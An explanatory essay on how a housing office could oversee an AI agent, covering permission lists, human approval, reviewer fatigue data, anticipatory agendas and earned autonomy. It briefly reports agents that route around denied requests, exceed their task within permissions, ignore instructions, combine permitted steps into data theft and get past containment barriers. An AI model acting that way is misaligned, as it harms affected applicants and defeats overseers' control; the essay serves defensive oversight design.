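The detective looking for the missing child needs a rule for which of the agent's steps to approve. The rule can't be based on the goal alone, because almost any step could help find the child. Lawyers, governments and software companies have suggested other starting points. The housing office could try four of them on its agent, which has access to the case files, the email account and the web, and has 4,000 applications to process.

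### Testing the permissions

On Friday the manager could have listed what her agent was able to do, though she could not say what it would do. That list can serve as the measure under review. The office would have to justify each tool and dataset the agent may use and each group of people it may contact.

The German judges similarly graded police powers by the widest use the wording allowed. An assessor who grades the housing agent this way doesn't have to predict its behaviour. If the agent can email any address, the assessor assumes it will email employers.

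Assessing the list of actions an agent is allowed to take restores the necessity step, because an assessor can compare two lists. A list that lets the agent write only to applicants is less intrusive than one that lets it write to anyone, and the office can test both on old files to see how much the less intrusive one slows the work. The list also helps with the legal basis, because if the office publishes it under a clear statute, applicants can find out whether anyone may contact their boss. A court can rule on the list too, since it stays the same even if the agent works differently each weekend.

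The manager and the office's data protection officer would write the list and defend it before launch. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives an example of how tight such a list can be. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company, uses an agent for its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that sets out which employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and a ceiling on the total payment. Salaries and bank details stay inside protected hardware, and the agent sees only reference codes. The hardware blocks anything the credential doesn't allow and logs the attempt.

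Payroll is much the same every month, so the director can write the credential quickly. Credentials for less routine work take more effort. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account of the company's programming agent, describes a sandbox (a closed environment that limits what the agent can reach) as safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new capability.

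An agent's permissions also give an incomplete picture of its risk. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a survey of 21 research proposals and five commercial agents, which found that a permission set in advance may not fit a later situation. Permission to check salaries with employers is harmless for most applicants but dangerous for the woman who has left a violent partner. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, adds that agents can keep within their permissions and still exceed the task. They are also designed to look for another way to proceed when a user denies a request. An assessor who removes email from an agent's permissions therefore has to grade what the agent could do with the web instead.

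An agent with permission to access data may use more of it than it needs. Google and several Singapore agencies tested agents that helped citizens apply for social assistance. According to IMDA, the agents put irrelevant personal details into the applications in a significant number of cases, sometimes because they treated everything they had received as required. A housing agent that did the same would pass on health records without violating its permissions.

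The largest drawback of worst-case grading is that the agent loses what made it useful. The method scores any agent that can email anyone as a serious intrusion (4) with a moderate benefit (2), however carefully it would have behaved. The office then has to remove that access and use the narrow agent, which clears fewer files.

### Testing the actions

The office could keep the wider access if a person approved the important steps. IMDA suggests requiring approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and anything else the user specifies. Emailing an employer qualifies because nobody can unsend the email, and opening a health record does because the data is sensitive. The ranking affects every applicant, but it is a single output that someone can check before the office relies on it.

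Approval restores necessity and balancing for the individual step. A caseworker who sees a proposed email, opens the file and finds payslips can refuse, because a milder way of checking the income is already there. The cost is her time:

Reviewers needed = actions a day × share referred × minutes per action ÷ minutes a reviewer works in a day

The housing agent took 10,000 actions over the weekend, or 5,000 a day. Suppose that 500 of them opened health records. Together with the 2,500 emails, that makes 3,000 actions for approval, or 30 per cent. A glance might take two minutes, but a reviewer who opens the file to see whether an email is needed might take five. If she can concentrate for six hours a day, the office needs:

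| Actions referred | Number a day | Reviewers at 2 minutes each | Reviewers at 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5,000 | 27.8 | 69.4 |
| Emails to employers and health records (30%) | 1,500 | 8.3 | 20.8 |
| One in ten | 500 | 2.8 | 6.9 |
| One in a hundred | 50 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

No housing office will have 21 reviewers on a Saturday, but the agent doesn't have to finish in a weekend. The 3,000 checks at five minutes each come to 250 hours, so one reviewer could do them in a little over eight weeks while the agent waited for her. A caseworker spending an hour on each file would need 4,000 hours to clear the backlog by hand. Much of the apparent conflict between speed and oversight comes from assuming that the agent must run at full speed.

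Approving a whole class of actions takes even less staff time. The manager could decide once that the agent may write to an employer only if the file has no payslip and the applicant has agreed, and a reviewer could then check one email in twenty. For 2,500 emails, that is 125 checks, or about ten hours. If only one email put someone in danger, the sample would probably miss it.

Dayos, a software company whose method IMDA describes, sorted its internal IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles about 60 per cent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer regularly audits a sample. For another 30 per cent, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer has to approve it. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes. The question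 about review is the useful one for the housing office, because if nobody can properly review a kind of action, that is a reason not to let the agent take it.

### What approvers catch

The staffing figures depend on the assumption that a reviewer who looks at an action also judges it. Evidence from programmers, who approve agents' actions all day, casts doubt on that assumption.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, reports that users approve 97 per cent of the agent's requests. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, from earlier in the year, gives a figure of 93 per cent. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate alone proves little, and results for commands known to be dangerous are more informative. According to Hyrax, a software blog that describes Anthropic's data, human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands,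 or 13.6 per cent. They blocked roughly 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. If the housing reviewer spent five minutes on each check, she would reach her fiftieth request after about four hours.

Many users stop checking altogether. Resilient Cyber reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that the share passes 40 per cent by 750 sessions. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that experienced users don't intervene much more often than new ones, which suggests that they aren't making up for fewer approvals by watching and stepping in when needed.

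*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents that handle files. Weak review by the user contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request did not tell the user what would happen to the files, and some reports involved both problems. A caseworker would have the same trouble judging a request that shows only an employer's address and a question about salary.

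Better wording can't fully solve this. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information a reviewer needs may lie outside the action. In *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a European Commission forum, Sirkkavaara (2026) gives the example of an agent that may read, export and delete data. Each step can pass a safety check, but the three in sequence are a way to steal the data. Sirkkavaara concluded that the AI Act's duty of oversight requires a recorded decision on every consequential action. Remy Wehrung replied that the earlier question was why anyone had granted the three permissions together. Sirkkavaara agreed that somebody must justify them, but argued that no outsider can check the justification without a record of what the agent did. Sirkkavaara develops a tool for keeping such records, but the argument doesn't depend on who supplies the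 tool.

The exchange suggests that an office needs both the list and the record, and that approval requests would be better if they showed everything the agent had already done with the same applicant's data. The caseworker could then see that the health record, the web search and the email were building a profile.

These figures affect the balancing step because the housing agent can keep running only if its reviewers prevent at least half of the harm. If they prevent 13.6 per cent, the result is 4 × 0.864 ÷ 2, or about 1.7, and the agent still has to stop.

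Automated reviewers might do better. Hyrax reports that Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent, and its rate didn't fall as the session went on. That would bring the result down to about 0.2. Automated review needn't stop the work either. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a customer's team in which about a tenth of sessions included a block. But a command that wipes a disk often looks dangerous, while the problem with an email to an employer comes from something in the applicant's file, or from a relationship that nobody has recorded. The office would have to test its reviewers, human or automated, on housing work.

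### Setting the overseer's duties in advance

Hyrax also reports that programmers reject 39 per cent of the plans an agent proposes but only 3 per cent of single requests. A rejected plan may only mean that the user wanted something else. Still, people seem to read plans, which present several steps together.

In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) propose that overseers do much of their work before the agent starts. The overseer writes a "normative agenda" that states the purposes of the task, the limits on what the agent may do, the considerations that should guide it where no rule fits, and the conditions under which it must stop and ask. Afterwards, the overseer reads the agent's records, looks for patterns and revises the agenda for the next run.

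The housing manager's agenda might define the purpose as deciding applications correctly within a reasonable time. That would restore the suitability step, because it would rule out in advance closing the files of people who don't answer within two days. The agenda might also require the agent to ask applicants for missing payslips before it contacts anyone else, and to stop when a file mentions violence. Such conditions let the manager do some of the balancing early, by weighing the kinds of harm she can imagine before any of them happens.

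Inspection is meant to catch actions that are harmless individually but cause harm together. Baum and colleagues imagine a research-group leader whose agent manages her correspondence. Each meeting it declines clashes with something else or looks unimportant. Over a week, however, most of the people it turns away are students who need supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. This pattern is visible only in the week's records. After seeing it, she can write into the agenda that supervision takes priority. The students have still lost a week, so for serious harm the agenda needs a condition that stops the agent earlier, such as a limit on how many kinds of record it may combine about one person.

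The manager would write the agenda, and the agent's provider would have to make it work, keep records she can read, and ensure that changes take effect before the next run. Baum and colleagues see no conflict with the AI Act's division of oversight between provider and deployer. They leave open whether writing an agenda could turn a deployer into a provider. If the manager wanted a German court to take her limits into account, she would also have to put them in binding, published rules, as the Hesse judgment required of the police.

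This kind of oversight mostly takes attention. Baum and colleagues warn that a person without support will fail at it even if the system is sound, and that agendas and inspection reports can create an illusion of control. They also want technical barriers, because an agent may ignore its agenda, as many of the purchasing assistants ignored a legal rule. Their account covers one person who oversees one or more agents, and they say it would need further work before it applied to an institution. In a housing office, for example, the manager, caseworkers and data protection officer may disagree about what the agenda should contain.

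Baum and colleagues also address harm that nobody could foresee, although this doesn't help to estimate it. They argue that the overseer owes an explanation to the people her agent harms even if she did nothing wrong, because she had the chance to take precautions. The applicant whose ex-partner's friend read the email could demand an explanation from the manager. This is a moral duty, and Baum and colleagues don't settle who should pay compensation.

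They conclude that the office should put off using a high-risk agent unless its records are readable and its agenda can be revised in time. They doubt that current agents meet these conditions, so for now their proposal might stop the housing agent too.

### Letting the agent earn autonomy

Some developers and researchers propose giving agents more freedom as they prove reliable, as employers usually do with new staff. The office would approve every email at first and check fewer once the agent had built up a good record. This would supply evidence for the balancing step, because the office could confirm benefits that had only been plausible and count harms it had previously guessed at. The office would decide when to relax approval, preferably with someone outside the project checking the figures. The main drawback is the long period of full review at the start.

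A clean record rules out common harms much sooner than rare ones. As a statistical rule of thumb, if there are no failures in n cases, one can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below 3/n. If all 2,500 emails caused no serious harm, the office could be fairly sure that the rate was below about one in 830, which excludes the rate of one in 500 considered earlier. To exclude a rate of one in 50,000, it would need 150,000 harmless emails, or 60 backlogs. It would also have to hear about each harm, and a woman who has had to move again may never write to the housing office to explain why.

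The record is also reliable only if reviewers catch mistakes. Suppose that 100 of 1,500 referred actions are wrong, and reviewers catch 13.6 per cent of them. The office would record about 14 mistakes, an error rate of under 1 per cent, when the true rate is nearly 7 per cent. Reviewers who have stopped paying attention therefore make the agent look ready for less review. Resilient Cyber quotes Anthropic's description of users' growing reliance on automatic approval as a "steady accumulation of trust". *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approvals may instead come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. IMDA advises organisations to track how often reviewers reject or change an action and how quickly they answer, since few rejections or very fast answers may mean that they have stopped checking. Planting mistakes, as in the tax office example, would give stronger evidence.

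Past reliability may not carry over to new work either. An agent's record of checking 2,500 salaries without trouble is little evidence of how it will chase rent arrears. It may not be the same agent, because the provider can replace the underlying model. IMDA recommends a fresh review after changes to the model, the tools or the setting, in a depth that depends on the risk. If oversight is based on the agent's record, a new model should send the agent back to full approval, at least for emails and health records. An office that had planned its staffing around lighter review would be reluctant to do that.

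IMDA relies less on the agent's record. It first considers how severe and reversible a mistake would be, and advises organisations to gradually expand an agent's users, tools and systems while monitoring it. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, introduced two coding agents in October 2025, at first only for its own staff, on low-risk systems and without connections to outside tool servers. It worked on central logging and a way to approve tool servers before it began extending access to other agencies, with outside contractors to follow. Better controls are a sounder reason than a clean record for giving an agent more freedom, because they still limit the damage when the agent meets a task it has never seen.

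### Which failures remain

| Failure in the original test | What helps | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants can't foresee the agent's methods | Published permissions or agenda | Unexpected uses of permitted data |
| Almost any act serves the goal | Agenda that states purposes and limits | Limits nobody thought to write down |
| There is no fixed measure to compare | Comparing permission lists | The agent's choices within its list |
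| Small intrusions add up on one person | Approval requests that show earlier steps; inspection | Harm done before anyone sees the pattern |
| Reviewers can't keep up | Referring fewer kinds of action; a slower agent | Fatigue |
| The agent ignores its instructions | Permissions that software or hardware enforces | Agents that break through the barriers |
| The agent changes after approval | A fresh review after each known change | Gradual drift |
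| Nobody can estimate the harm | A performance record | Rare or unreported harm |
| Affected people don't know, or the user is private | None of the four | The whole problem |

An office could combine the four. It might publish a permission list and an agenda, have someone approve emails and health records at a pace she can sustain, and relax approval only for actions it can undo. A court or an inspector could then apply the test to something definite. If the narrow agent clears a third as many files, as supposed earlier, 250 hours of review would let the office handle about 2,700 more applications, which is under six minutes of review for each additional application. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the reviewer prevents.

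None of this helps much if an agent gets past its barriers, as the laboratory agents did, so the office also needs a way to cut the agent off from outside.

Rare harm also remains unmeasured. No affordable trial could show that the office's emails won't put anyone in danger, so if the office has to show this, it should ask applicants for payslips instead.

The people an agent affects are also no better informed. An applicant can't learn from a permission list on a website that the agent has read her health record. Baum and colleagues think that affected people should be able to challenge what an agent did, but they acknowledge that this takes legal standing and resources, which their proposal can't supply. Private users may never write a list or an agenda.

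IMDA tells organisations to let users know when they are dealing with an agent and to give them a human contact, but the employer who receives a salary query and the applicant it concerns are not users in that sense. The housing office could easily narrow this gap by giving both of them the same information and sending the applicant a copy of each email. She would then at least know that someone at her firm had read it.
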